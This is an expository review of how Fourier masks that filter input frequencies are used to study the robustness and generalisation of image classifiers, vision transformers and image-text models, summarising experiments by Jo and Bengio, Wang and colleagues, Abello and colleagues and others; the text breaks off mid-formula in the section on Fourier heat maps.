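# Fourier masks as a tool for understanding robustness and generalisation in neural networks

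## Spatial frequencies in images and what a Fourier mask does

A Fourier mask is an array of weights that multiplies the Fourier transform of an input, entry by entry, before the result is transformed back. Researchers apply such masks to the inputs of trained neural networks to find out which frequencies the networks use. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in pixel values and return one label from a fixed list ("cat", "truck"). A classifier learns from labelled pictures which features to use, and nobody chooses them by hand. Researchers can use a mask to weaken or remove some frequencies and see whether the label changes. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) used this method to look for the input frequencies essential to a trained network's decisions in *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*.

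A spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across an image, measured in cycles per image. A picket fence might have 5 cycles per image when photographed from close up and 50 when photographed from far away.

### An image as a sum of waves

A grey-scale image of N by N pixels is a table of N² brightness values. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves without losing information. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (Field, 1987) illustrates this with a row of 18 pixels, whose brightness values carry the same information as the amplitudes of nine sine and nine cosine functions. The transform replaces pixels, which have exact positions but no particular frequency, with waves that each have an exact frequency and span the whole row.

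Write x(m, n) for the brightness in row m and column n, both counted from 0. The transform and its inverse are

$$X(u,v)=\sum_{m,\,n}e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}\,x(m,n),\qquad x(m,n)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,\,v}e^{2\pi i(um+vn)/N}\,X(u,v).$$

In each sum, both indices run from 0 to N − 1. Here i is the square root of −1, and $e^{i\theta}$ means cos θ + i sin θ. The coefficient X(u, v) measures how strongly the image matches a wave that completes u cycles from top to bottom and v cycles from left to right. Some papers place the scale factor elsewhere. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) divides the forward sum by the square root of the number of pixels, which rescales the coefficients but does not change the filtered images. A colour image needs one calculation per channel.

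Each coefficient is a complex number whose size sets the wave's amplitude, or how much contrast it contributes, and whose angle sets its phase, or the position of its bright stripes. The pair (u, v) gives the direction in which brightness rises and falls, and the stripes run at right angles to it. At u = v = 0 the exponent is zero, so the sum is the total of all pixel values, which is N² times the mean brightness. Removing this zero-frequency term, also called the DC component, shifts the mean brightness to zero.

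Because an image is sampled only at whole pixels, an index u above N/2 produces the same values as the negative frequency u − N. The highest frequency along either axis is therefore N/2 cycles per image. Researchers usually shift the array to put the zero-frequency term at the centre. A point's distance from the centre then gives the wave's frequency, and its angle gives the wave's direction. Each real-valued wave occupies two points on opposite sides of the centre.

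Amplitude and phase carry very different information about an image. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, a study of neurons in the visual system, used one set of images with natural phases and random amplitudes, and another with natural amplitudes and random phases. Edges largely survived in the first set. A mask whose weights are zero or positive changes only the amplitudes, so the waves it lets through keep their positions.

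### Multiplying by a mask

Let $\mathcal{F}$ stand for the transform, $M$ for the mask and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. The filtered image is

$$\bar{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal{F}x).$$

A mask weight of 1 keeps a frequency, 0 removes it, and a value in between weakens it. A low-pass mask keeps the frequencies below a cut-off, a high-pass mask keeps those above a cut-off, and a band-pass mask keeps those between two cut-offs. The network's weights stay fixed, so any change in its output comes from the change in the input.

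Four samples are enough to see the arithmetic. Take the signal 3, 1, 3, 1. In one dimension the transform is X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/4), and the four coefficients are:

- X(0) = 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8
- X(1) = 3 − i − 3 + i = 0
- X(2) = 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4
- X(3) = 3 + i − 3 − i = 0

A mask of 1, 0, 0, 0 keeps only the first coefficient, 8. The inverse transform divides it by four and gives 2, 2, 2, 2, the signal's mean at every position. A mask of 0, 0, 1, 0 keeps only the third coefficient, 4, and gives 1, −1, 1, −1, the highest frequency that four samples can represent. The two filtered signals add up to the original signal, 3, 1, 3, 1.

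A mask can turn a real signal into a complex one, but this signal doesn't show that because its coefficients at k = 1 and k = 3 are zero. The signal 4, 0, 0, 0 has coefficients 4, 4, 4, 4. Keeping only X(1) gives the complex values 1, i, −1, −i, while keeping both X(1) and X(3) gives the real values 2, 0, −2, 0. For any real image, the coefficients at (u, v) and (−u, −v) are complex conjugates, with equal amplitude and opposite phase, so their imaginary parts cancel when the inverse transform adds them. A mask with real weights preserves this cancellation for every image only if it is symmetric about the origin, M(u, v) = M(−u, −v).

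Discs and rings around the centre meet this condition, but a mask drawn at random, entry by entry, generally does not. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) discard any imaginary part left by the inverse transform. This doesn't change the result for a symmetric mask, but for an asymmetric one it is equivalent to replacing each weight with the average of itself and its partner. In the example, the real part of 1, i, −1, −i is 1, 0, −1, 0, which is half of 2, 0, −2, 0. The effect can be large. Jo and Bengio's random mask removes each entry with probability 0.1, so discarding the imaginary part afterwards would leave about 81% of the paired waves at full strength and 18% at half strength, and remove only 1%.

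### Low and high frequencies in a photograph

Low frequencies carry the broad layout of a photograph, such as a bright sky over dark ground or the blurred shape of an animal against grass. High frequencies carry fur, foliage, film grain and sharp outlines. A low-pass mask therefore blurs the image, while a high-pass mask leaves thin contours and texture on flat grey. Edges appear in both ranges because a sharp step contains waves of every frequency.

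The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude, and in natural images it falls steeply as frequency rises. Jo and Bengio give the usual form of the law, in which power is proportional to 1/f^(2−η), where f is spatial frequency and η is a small number that varies with the type of image. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* cut one photograph of the Okavango Delta into fifteen patches, from smooth sky to tangled branches, and found an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies. At high frequencies, power departed from the law because of camera calibration, blur in the optics or later processing, so the highest frequencies of a photograph partly reflect the camera and processing. Individual images vary more than that one scene suggests. *Nature in motion* reports amplitude exponents from 0.8 to 1.6, with an average near 1.2, and the exponent for power is twice as large.

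Power falls as frequency rises because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) shows that their correlation is strong and weakens with distance. Suppose two neighbours have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum, the low-frequency part of the pair, then has (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times the variance of their difference, the high-frequency part.

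That explains the fall but not its shape. Part of the shape comes from edges, because the amplitude of a single sharp step falls as 1/f and its power as 1/f². Another explanation starts from scale invariance, meaning that the statistics of scenes stay the same when one zooms in or out. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found this property in pictures taken in the woods. It could arise if a scene is a collage of regions whose sizes follow a power law. Balboa and colleagues (2001), in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, defended the simpler explanation by edges and showed that it fits a wide variety of region sizes. Masking experiments rely only on the spectrum's power law, whichever explanation is right.

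If power falls exactly as 1/f², the ring from 4 to 8 cycles per image holds about as much power as the ring from 64 to 128, although the outer ring has 256 times as many coefficients. In an image 256 pixels wide, half of all the power apart from the zero-frequency term then lies below roughly 10 cycles per image, in under 1% of the coefficients. Two masks that remove equal areas of the frequency plane can therefore remove very different amounts of contrast. For the same reason, an image can stay recognisable after losing most of its coefficients. Jo and Bengio applied a low-pass mask of radius 4.25 to 32-by-32 photographs of house numbers, which kept 61 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel, and the digits remained readable.

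### Sufficient, needed, or merely sensitive

Researchers put masks to three uses, and the results answer different questions.

A retention test keeps only some frequencies and checks whether the network still answers correctly. Success means that those frequencies suffice. A deletion test removes some frequencies and keeps the rest, and failure means that the network needed what went missing. A noise test leaves the image whole and adds random noise that a mask has confined to one band:

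$$x'=x+\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal{F}\eta),$$

where η is the noise before filtering. The loss of accuracy measures the network's sensitivity to disturbance in that band.

The three need not agree. In the earlier example 3, 1, 3, 1, suppose a rule answers "striped" whenever X(2) exceeds 2. Frequency 2 is sufficient because it passes the retention test, and it is needed because deleting it makes the rule fail. If the rule is instead "X(2) exceeds 2 or X(0) exceeds 6", either frequency is sufficient alone, so neither is needed. A deletion test on frequency 2 would then find no effect, although the rule uses it.

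A classifier can be sensitive to noise at a frequency that is neither sufficient nor necessary for its answer. For example, the rule might be "X(2) exceeds 2 and the amplitude of X(1) is below 1". The signal contains nothing at frequency 1, so keeping only that frequency leaves a zero signal, and deleting it changes nothing. But noise that raises the amplitude there to 1 or more changes the answer. Something similar could happen at high frequencies, where photographs have little power to delete and noise of ordinary strength can swamp the signal.

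### Generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is a network's success on data outside its training set. The usual measure is accuracy on a test set that the developers withheld from training, and in symbols it is the expected value of a score that is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x)=y\},$$

with g the network, x an image and y its true label. Withheld images normally come from the same collection as the training images. Jo and Bengio point out that a network can therefore score well by picking up superficial statistics that both sets share. An out-of-distribution test is harder, since its data differ systematically from the training data, as when a network trained on photographs has to label sketches.

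Robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Common corruptions are ordinary degradations such as random noise, blur and altered contrast. Adversarial perturbations are small changes that an attacker computes for the purpose of making a network answer wrongly, and people usually still recognise the altered picture without difficulty. Wang and colleagues write adversarial robustness as accuracy in the worst case within a distance ε of each image:

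$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\min_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{g(x')=y\}.$$

An image counts only if no permitted change makes the network's answer wrong. In their own experiments, ε was 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or eight steps of an ordinary 256-level pixel.

Adversarial training adds such perturbed images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Jo and Bengio describe it as the most popular defence, but warn that it tends to depend on the attack method used in training and does not guarantee protection against others.

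### The frequency of an input and the frequency of a function

The same literature uses "frequency" in two senses, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about masks. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image frequency from function frequency, which it calls response frequency. Image frequency describes how brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. Function frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as the input changes. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, the function's input space has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and its frequencies refer to movement through that space.

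The image frequencies a function depends on do not determine how quickly its output oscillates as the input changes. For example, the function x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3) responds only to the highest frequency of a four-sample signal, but it is linear, so its output changes smoothly and never oscillates. The sine of a thousand times an image's mean brightness depends only on the image's zero-frequency term, yet it oscillates rapidly as the brightness changes.

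The well-known finding that networks learn low frequencies first is about the frequencies of the function being learned, not spatial frequencies in images. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network's input was a single number. It fitted the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, even when the latter had up to ten times the amplitude. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) gave theoretical support for this bias in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, deriving a learning time that grows as k² for a one-dimensional function of frequency k. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) also found the bias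 in larger, modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

None of this implies that a classifier learns the low frequencies of its images first. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, call the confusion widespread and argue that for image frequency the order depends on the dataset. They rely on an equation from earlier work by Pinson and colleagues for a kernel r, the small array of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image:

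$$\frac{d\,|(Qr)_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|(Qr)_j|^2\,|(Q\phi)_j|\,(s-a).$$

Q is the Fourier transform, j labels an image frequency and c is a constant. φ is one of the main patterns in the class averages of the training images, s is that pattern's strength in the data, and a is the strength the network has acquired so far. The kernel's power grows fastest at the frequencies where φ has a large amplitude. Networks often learn low image frequencies early because, in photographs, φ usually has a large amplitude there. If the classes in a dataset differed mainly in fine texture, networks should learn high frequencies first.

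Fridovich-Keil and colleagues put both kinds of frequency into one experiment. They disturbed the training labels by an amount

$$S(x)=b\,\bigl(1+\sin(2\pi\nu\langle x,W_k\rangle)\bigr),$$

where b sets the strength of the disturbance and ⟨x, W_k⟩ measures how much of a wave W_k, with image frequency k, the picture x contains. The function frequency ν says how fast the disturbance oscillates as that amount changes. With ν fixed, the network fitted the disturbance most readily when k was low but not zero. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offer several possible reasons: natural images vary more along those directions, their high-frequency components are weak, or the convolutional design itself favours low image frequencies. Their experiment does not separate these.

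## Removing fixed frequency bands from test images

The simplest masking experiment involves one choice, a radius r. Coefficients within distance r of the centre of the shifted array form the low part of the image, and the rest form the high part. Wang and colleagues write z for the transform of an image x and $(c_i,c_j)$ for the centre of the array, and define

$$z_l(i,j)=\begin{cases}z(i,j)&\text{if } d\big((i,j),(c_i,c_j)\big)\le r\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad z_h(i,j)=z(i,j)-z_l(i,j),$$

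where d is Euclidean distance. The inverse transform turns $z_l$ into a blurred image $x_l$ and $z_h$ into an image of fine detail $x_h$. The two add up to x, and the experimenter scores the network on each. With only two parts, keeping one means deleting the other, so accuracy on $x_l$ is at once a retention test of the low frequencies and a deletion test of the high ones.

### Crossing filtered and unfiltered images

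In 2017 Jo and Bengio asked how networks that fail on adversarial perturbations can still label new photographs so well. They suspected that networks learn surface statistics, meaning regularities in pixel values that correlate with the classes in a particular dataset, without learning what the objects are. To test this, they needed altered images that people could still recognise but that had different statistics from the originals.

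They made two altered versions of each dataset. A radial mask kept the coefficients within 4.25 of the centre for the house numbers and within 11 for CIFAR-10, which is 377 of 1,024 per colour channel. A random mask deleted each coefficient with probability 0.1. They drew the random mask once, with a different pattern for each channel, and applied it to every image. They then trained ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, on one version and tested them on all three. A fourth training set combined the three versions. For the 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, the test errors were:

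| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Radial mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Radial mask | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random mask | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% |

The widest gap between two test sets was 28.29 percentage points, for the network trained on randomly masked images. On house numbers, no gap exceeded 7.89 points. Depth made little difference. With unfiltered CIFAR-10 training images, the gap was 20.21 points for a 92-layer network and 18.15 for the 200-layer one.

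Jo and Bengio argue that people recognise the objects in all three versions, so a network that had learned the objects should do about equally well on all three. The networks did not, so Jo and Bengio conclude that they must have relied on something that the masks changed. The claim about people rests on sample pictures, since Jo and Bengio chose the masks by eye and did not compare the networks' scores with measured human scores.

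Unfamiliarity with filtered images can't alone explain why the network trained on full images failed on low-pass ones; it had also come to depend on the high frequencies. In the table, its error was 18 points higher on low-pass test images than on full ones. A network trained on low-pass images had never seen high frequencies, yet its error fell slightly, from 7.07% to 6.35%, when the test images contained them. Both switches alter an image by the same amount, since the two versions differ by $x_h$ in each case.

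The network did not have to depend on the high frequencies that the mask removed. A network trained and tested on low-pass images had an error rate only 1.85 percentage points higher than one trained and tested on full images, which is a rough measure of the information the mask destroyed. The remaining 16.3 points of the accuracy loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. For house numbers, where the mask was much tighter, the same calculation gives about 3.0 points for lost information and 3.4 for the mismatch.

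*Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) applied low-pass masks to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained from scratch on the filtered images were more accurate at a given mask radius than pre-trained ones, so the pre-trained networks had left usable low and medium frequencies unused. The pre-trained networks' accuracy rose slowly up to a radius of about 7, quickly from there to 56, and slowly beyond that.

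Smooth filters cause failures similar to those caused by sharp cut-offs, which leave ripples beside edges that might confuse a network by themselves. Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used Gaussian filters, which weaken frequencies gradually. With a standard deviation of one pixel and a kernel seven pixels wide, low-pass filtering cut a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 25.95%. They then doubled the training set by adding a randomly filtered copy of each image. Accuracy rose to 89.86% on the blurred images and fell by one percentage point on the originals. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same blur cut accuracy from 71.41% to 43.62%, and the extra training images raised it to 59.99%.

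Jo and Bengio found the same remedy (last row of the table) but doubted that it taught networks anything about objects. They thought the network had probably learned a superficial tolerance of several kinds of image statistics, and they compared the remedy with adversarial training, whose protection is similarly narrow. The experiment can't settle whether they were right, because a network that recognised the objects would get the same results as one that only tolerated all three spectra. It does show that a low score on blurred images reflects the training data as much as the network's design.

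### Labels from detail that people can barely see

Wang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and split test images at r = 12 into a low-frequency part, $x_l$, and a high-frequency part, $x_h$. They picked out eight images for which the network labelled the original and $x_h$ correctly but $x_l$ wrongly. To a person, each $x_l$ looks almost identical to the original, and each $x_h$ looks nearly black.

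In a 2020 account of the work, Wang and colleagues put the number of such images at about 600. If all 600 come from CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000, the pattern holds for about 6% of test images. It also seems specific to frequency. When Wang and colleagues split images by singular value decomposition, another standard way of separating an image's main structure from its residue, they found far fewer such cases. They took this as a sign that the network was using more than random noise.

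The proposed explanation assumes that people perceive only $x_l$ when they label images, while a network receives both $x_l$ and $x_h$. The network is trained only to match the labels, so it may use $x_h$ wherever $x_h$ correlates with them. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of individual training images. A correlation between fine detail and class can hold throughout a dataset, including its test images, and using it then raises the test score.

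Wang and colleagues used the same idea to study why networks learn general patterns from correct labels when they can also memorise randomly shuffled ones. They trained one network on correct labels for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and another on shuffled labels for 300 epochs, which it needed to reach a comparable training accuracy. During training, they also scored each network on low-pass copies of its training images, with r set to 4, 8, 12 and 16. At r = 4, the first network labelled about 40% of the copies correctly after one epoch, while the second learned almost nothing from these low frequencies.

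Their interpretation is that shuffling breaks the link between an object's broad appearance and its label. The network must then memorise images one by one, and low frequencies offer no advantage. With correct labels, low frequencies come first because they predict the label best and so reduce the training loss fastest. Wang and colleagues checked this by training networks on only one part of each image and testing them on complete images:

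| Radius r | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

Guessing gives 10% with ten classes, so two of the four networks trained on high parts did no better than chance, and the one at r = 16 did only slightly better. The high parts may still hold information about class, because the test images contained strong low frequencies that those networks had never seen. Yedla and Dubey tested on filtered images, and their network reached 84.87% on high-pass CIFAR-10 images once its training set included filtered copies. Their Gaussian high-pass filter keeps more of the middle frequencies than a sharp cut at r = 12, so this accuracy isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' result. Still, Wang and colleagues' table is better evidence about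 what carries over to complete images than about how much information the high part contains.

### The argument for a trade-off

Wang and colleagues use the same account to derive a conflict between accuracy and adversarial robustness. They assume that people see only the low-frequency part $x_l$ of an image x, so the correct label of x is also the correct label of $x_l$. They also assume that for some image the network gives different answers on x and $x_l$. If the network labels that x correctly, it labels $x_l$ wrongly. When the permitted distance ε is larger than $d(x,x_l)$, $x_l$ is a permitted alteration of x, so a network that is accurate on x fails the worst-case test of robustness on that image.

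The argument is valid, but its condition on ε is hard to meet for images with sharp edges. Take a 32-by-32 image whose left half is dark and right half bright. Deleting every frequency above 12 changes the pixels beside the edge by one eighth of the step in brightness. If the step is more than 64 of the 256 brightness levels, those pixels change by more than 8 levels, the limit Wang and colleagues set in their adversarial training. For a photograph with sharp brightness steps of that size, $x_l$ lies outside the usual limit, and the argument does not apply to the much smaller perturbations that attackers use. The argument also covers only one image and one network, and it does not apply to a network that gives the same answer on x and $x_l$.

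Wang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that high frequencies are one cause of adversarial vulnerability among several. They made a network less responsive to high frequencies by smoothing the kernels of its first layer, mixing each weight with its neighbours. If dependence on high frequencies were the main cause, this should have removed most of the vulnerability. Strong smoothing raised accuracy under projected gradient descent, an iterative attack, only from 0.3% to 8.6% (ε = 0.03), while an adversarially trained network reached 40.3%. The smoothing also cut accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 63.1%.

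### Rings of equal energy

Splitting the spectrum at a single radius creates two parts that differ greatly in contrast, and a researcher who chooses the radius by eye also decides what counts as "high" frequency. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, Hirata and Wang, 2021) instead divides the spectrum into disjoint rings and deletes one ring at a time. A ring's importance is the resulting fall in accuracy.

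Abello and colleagues set the ring boundaries so that each ring held the same share of the test set's average energy. They used five rings with 20% each for the two datasets of 32-by-32 images, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. For the two datasets of 160-by-160 images, one of faces and one of ImageNet animals in nine groups, they used ten rings with 10% each. The rings are diamond-shaped because they measured distance from the centre as the sum of the horizontal and vertical frequencies. They never deleted the zero-frequency term, because removing the mean brightness severely distorts an image.

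Abello and colleagues define the "energy" of a coefficient as its magnitude, whereas the usual definition squares the magnitude. The mean squared error from deleting a ring is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes in it, so deleting rings of equal energy in the usual sense would distort images equally. With Abello and colleagues' rings, the distortion is greatest for the inner rings and falls towards the outer ones. An inner ring can therefore look important simply because deleting it distorts the image more.

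The important frequencies differed between datasets. Deleting the second or third of the five rings did the most harm for house numbers, while deleting the third or fourth did the most harm for CIFAR-10. The lower rings mattered most for ImageNet animals and for faces, although the second ring was slightly more important than the first for some face networks. Three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) gave curves of similar shape on any one dataset. Abello and colleagues also varied network depth on the faces and found that it had little effect on the shape.

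Abello and colleagues then divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared error of the deletion. This ratio measures how much accuracy an attacker could destroy per unit of visible change. It was highest for middle to high frequencies on all four datasets. For the two datasets of larger images, this was because the distortion shrank faster than the loss of accuracy, not because the outer rings mattered more in absolute terms. They suggested that "mid-frequency" bias would be a better name than high-frequency bias.

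Results from different datasets disagree partly because frequency is measured in cycles per image. A 32-pixel image has no frequency above 16 cycles per image along either axis, so frequencies that count as high in CIFAR-10 would be fairly low in a 160-pixel photograph. Wang and colleagues' cutoff at r = 12 separates layout from fine detail in a CIFAR-10 image, but in a larger photograph it would put most of the visible detail into the high-frequency part.

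### From using high frequencies to explaining generalisation

These experiments show that ordinary convolutional networks can use high frequencies and often come to depend on them. They are also evidence against high frequencies being the reason networks generalise, because networks trained on only low frequencies reached most of the accuracy of networks trained on complete images. In Jo and Bengio's table, a network trained without frequencies above 11 cycles labelled 93.65% of complete test images correctly, only 1.13 points fewer than the network trained on complete images. The gap was larger in Wang and colleagues' results, where accuracy was 85.6% after training on complete images and 75.16% after training on the low-frequency part at r = 12. The two teams trained differently, which may explain the discrepancy: Jo and Bengio added random crops and mirror images, and Wang and colleagues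 rescaled the filtered images.

Evidence is mixed on whether networks that generalise better rely more on high frequencies. Wang and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations within each small batch of images, made networks rely more on high frequencies. They suggest that it improves accuracy partly by amplifying faint signals. In line with this, batch normalisation sped up training least when the training images contained only frequencies up to r = 4. Mix-up, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also increased the use of high frequencies. But in the same tests, ResNets were more accurate than older convolutional networks and relied less on high frequencies.

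Abello and colleagues thought it unlikely that a high-frequency bias could explain all of networks' brittleness or their ability to generalise, because the importance of frequency bands varied more with the dataset than with anything else they examined. They suspected that the bias is largely a property of the data.

The best defence of Wang and colleagues' 2020 account rests on its weaker claim, that nothing in ordinary training restricts a network to low frequencies, so it learns a mixture of low and high ones. They deny that networks have any inherent tendency to capture high frequencies. Their claim is consistent with Abello and colleagues' finding that the mixture depends on the data. It also gives the few extra points of accuracy some importance, since a network may gain them from details peculiar to one dataset and then lose them on similar images from elsewhere. This defence is persuasive,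 but it leaves the account explaining only some oddities of generalisation rather than generalisation itself.

Removing frequencies can both harm and help object detection, in which a network must locate objects as well as label them. Wang and colleagues ran a standard detector on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its mean average precision, a score that combines finding objects and labelling them, was 35.6% on the original images, 27.5% on the low-frequency part at r = 128 and 10.7% on the high-frequency part. Some of the loss is expected because blurring makes small objects disappear. But in 1,684 images the detector recognised some objects better after blurring, and Wang and colleagues could see no reason for this in the pictures.

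### Vision transformers

The early experiments used convolutional networks, whose kernels compare neighbouring pixels and so respond readily to fine detail. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses self-attention to relate every patch to every other. Several teams asked whether this design changes which frequencies a network uses.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, compared the vision transformer ViT-B with two ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. ViT-B was the most accurate on unfiltered ImageNet images, with 82.0% against 79.8% for the 50-layer ResNet and 81.6% for the 101-layer one. It was also the most accurate on low-pass images, but both ResNets were more accurate than ViT-B on high-pass images. The paper's mask formula compares the cut-off with the smaller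 of a coefficient's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. Taken literally, the low-pass mask keeps a cross that includes high frequencies along both axes. A square mask would use the larger distance, so this may be a misprint.

Other tests produced the same ranking. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than transformers under low-pass masks, and transformers lost it fastest under high-pass masks. A 50-layer ResNet was more accurate than a large transformer under wide low-pass masks but less accurate under narrow ones. MLP-Mixers, which also work on patches but without self-attention, followed the pattern of the convolutional networks, so working on patches can't fully explain why transformers differ from convolutional networks. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) applied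 low-pass filters to ImageNet and found that convolutional networks depended more on high frequencies than transformers did.

Training can change how well a transformer uses high frequencies. Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B to imitate the answers of a convolutional network, which raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, mostly through better use of high frequencies. Data augmentation also raised accuracy, from a baseline of 76.7%. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, raised it to 80.8%, Mix-up to 79.9%, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, to 78.8%. The three methods ranked in the same order on low-pass images but in the reverse order on high-pass images, another sign that higher overall accuracy does not always come with better use of fine detail.

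Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, repeated the experiment with convolutional networks and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), applying low-pass masks of increasing width to images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on natural images rose as the masks let in higher frequencies, until it matched the network's accuracy on unmasked images. This supports the earlier finding that both families use high frequencies. The difference they report between the families concerns adversarial images, so it doesn't test the ranking from 2021 and 2022.

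### Image-text models

Networks that learn from captioned images can classify without a fixed list of labels by comparing a picture with a written description of each class and choosing the closest match. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for one such model, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, without changing its weights. Their benchmark has 17 out-of-distribution tests, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. People had classified the same images after seeing each for 200 milliseconds.

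The shape bias test uses 1,200 images that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The score is the share of answers that match the shape, among trials in which the model names one of the two objects. Error consistency measures how far the model and a person make mistakes on the same images, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test condition | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
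|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Resized to 64 by 64 pixels and back | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 2.5 pixels | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| People, original images | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

The blur is strong. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ in pixels multiplies a frequency of f cycles per image by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2/N^2}$. With σ = 2.5 and N = 224, that halves the amplitude at 17 cycles per image and leaves about 0.2% of it at 50. Yet accuracy fell by only six points. This is far less than in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since Wolff and colleagues used 16 broad classes and many of their images were already distorted. Still, the model could clearly recognise objects by their coarse shape without retraining.

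On the mixed images, the model classified by texture in 40% of the trials that counted when fine detail was available, and in 4% after blurring. It had been using high frequencies heavily for decisions it could also make without them. Shape bias doesn't measure overall accuracy, so it could in principle rise while a model gets more images wrong. That is unlikely to explain the increase here, because accuracy fell only modestly and error consistency rose.

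Wolff and colleagues found similar gains in almost all the models they tested, including ordinary ResNets. Other researchers had turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier and attributed its unusually human-like shape bias of 0.99 to its training as a generator. But Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen first shrinks its inputs to 64 by 64 pixels, and the table shows that shrinking alone moves an ordinary image-text model most of the way to that score. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, so the effect of routine preprocessing can be mistaken for a property of the network.

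In vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, the question may also affect which frequencies matter. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how the internal signals of three image encoders divide among low, middle and high frequencies at each layer. Each encoder had its own profile, which hardly changed across six benchmarks or after further training. The network's design and pre-training therefore seem to matter more than Abello and colleagues suggested. However, the profile describes only the signals inside the encoder, and doesn't show how removing frequencies from the image changes the answer, as a masking test does.

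A standard encoder receives only the image, so the question can have an effect only later, where the model combines text and image. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that the wording of the prompt changed which spatial scales the model used. This evidence comes from the model's attention to the image, not from masked inputs. Most of the weight fell in the middle two of four bands, which contain much of what earlier work had called high frequency. If masking experiments confirm the effect of the prompt, a vision-language model will have no single frequency profile, and its score on filtered images will hold only for the prompts tested.

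## Adding noise to one frequency band at a time

A noise test keeps all of the photograph's frequencies and uses the mask to confine added noise to one band. The experimenter sets the strength of the noise, and so must decide what counts as equal noise at different frequencies. If a photograph's power falls as 1/f², the amplitude of its individual waves falls as 1/f. Relative to the photograph's own waves, an added wave of fixed amplitude is then eight times as strong at 16 cycles per image as at 2. A network may therefore look fragile at high frequencies partly because the test is harsher there.

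### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks with one wave at a time. For each position (i, j) in the frequency plane, they built a real-valued pattern $U_{i,j}$ whose transform is zero everywhere except at (i, j) and at its partner on the opposite side of the centre. They scaled the pattern to a norm of 1, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The disturbed image is

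$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

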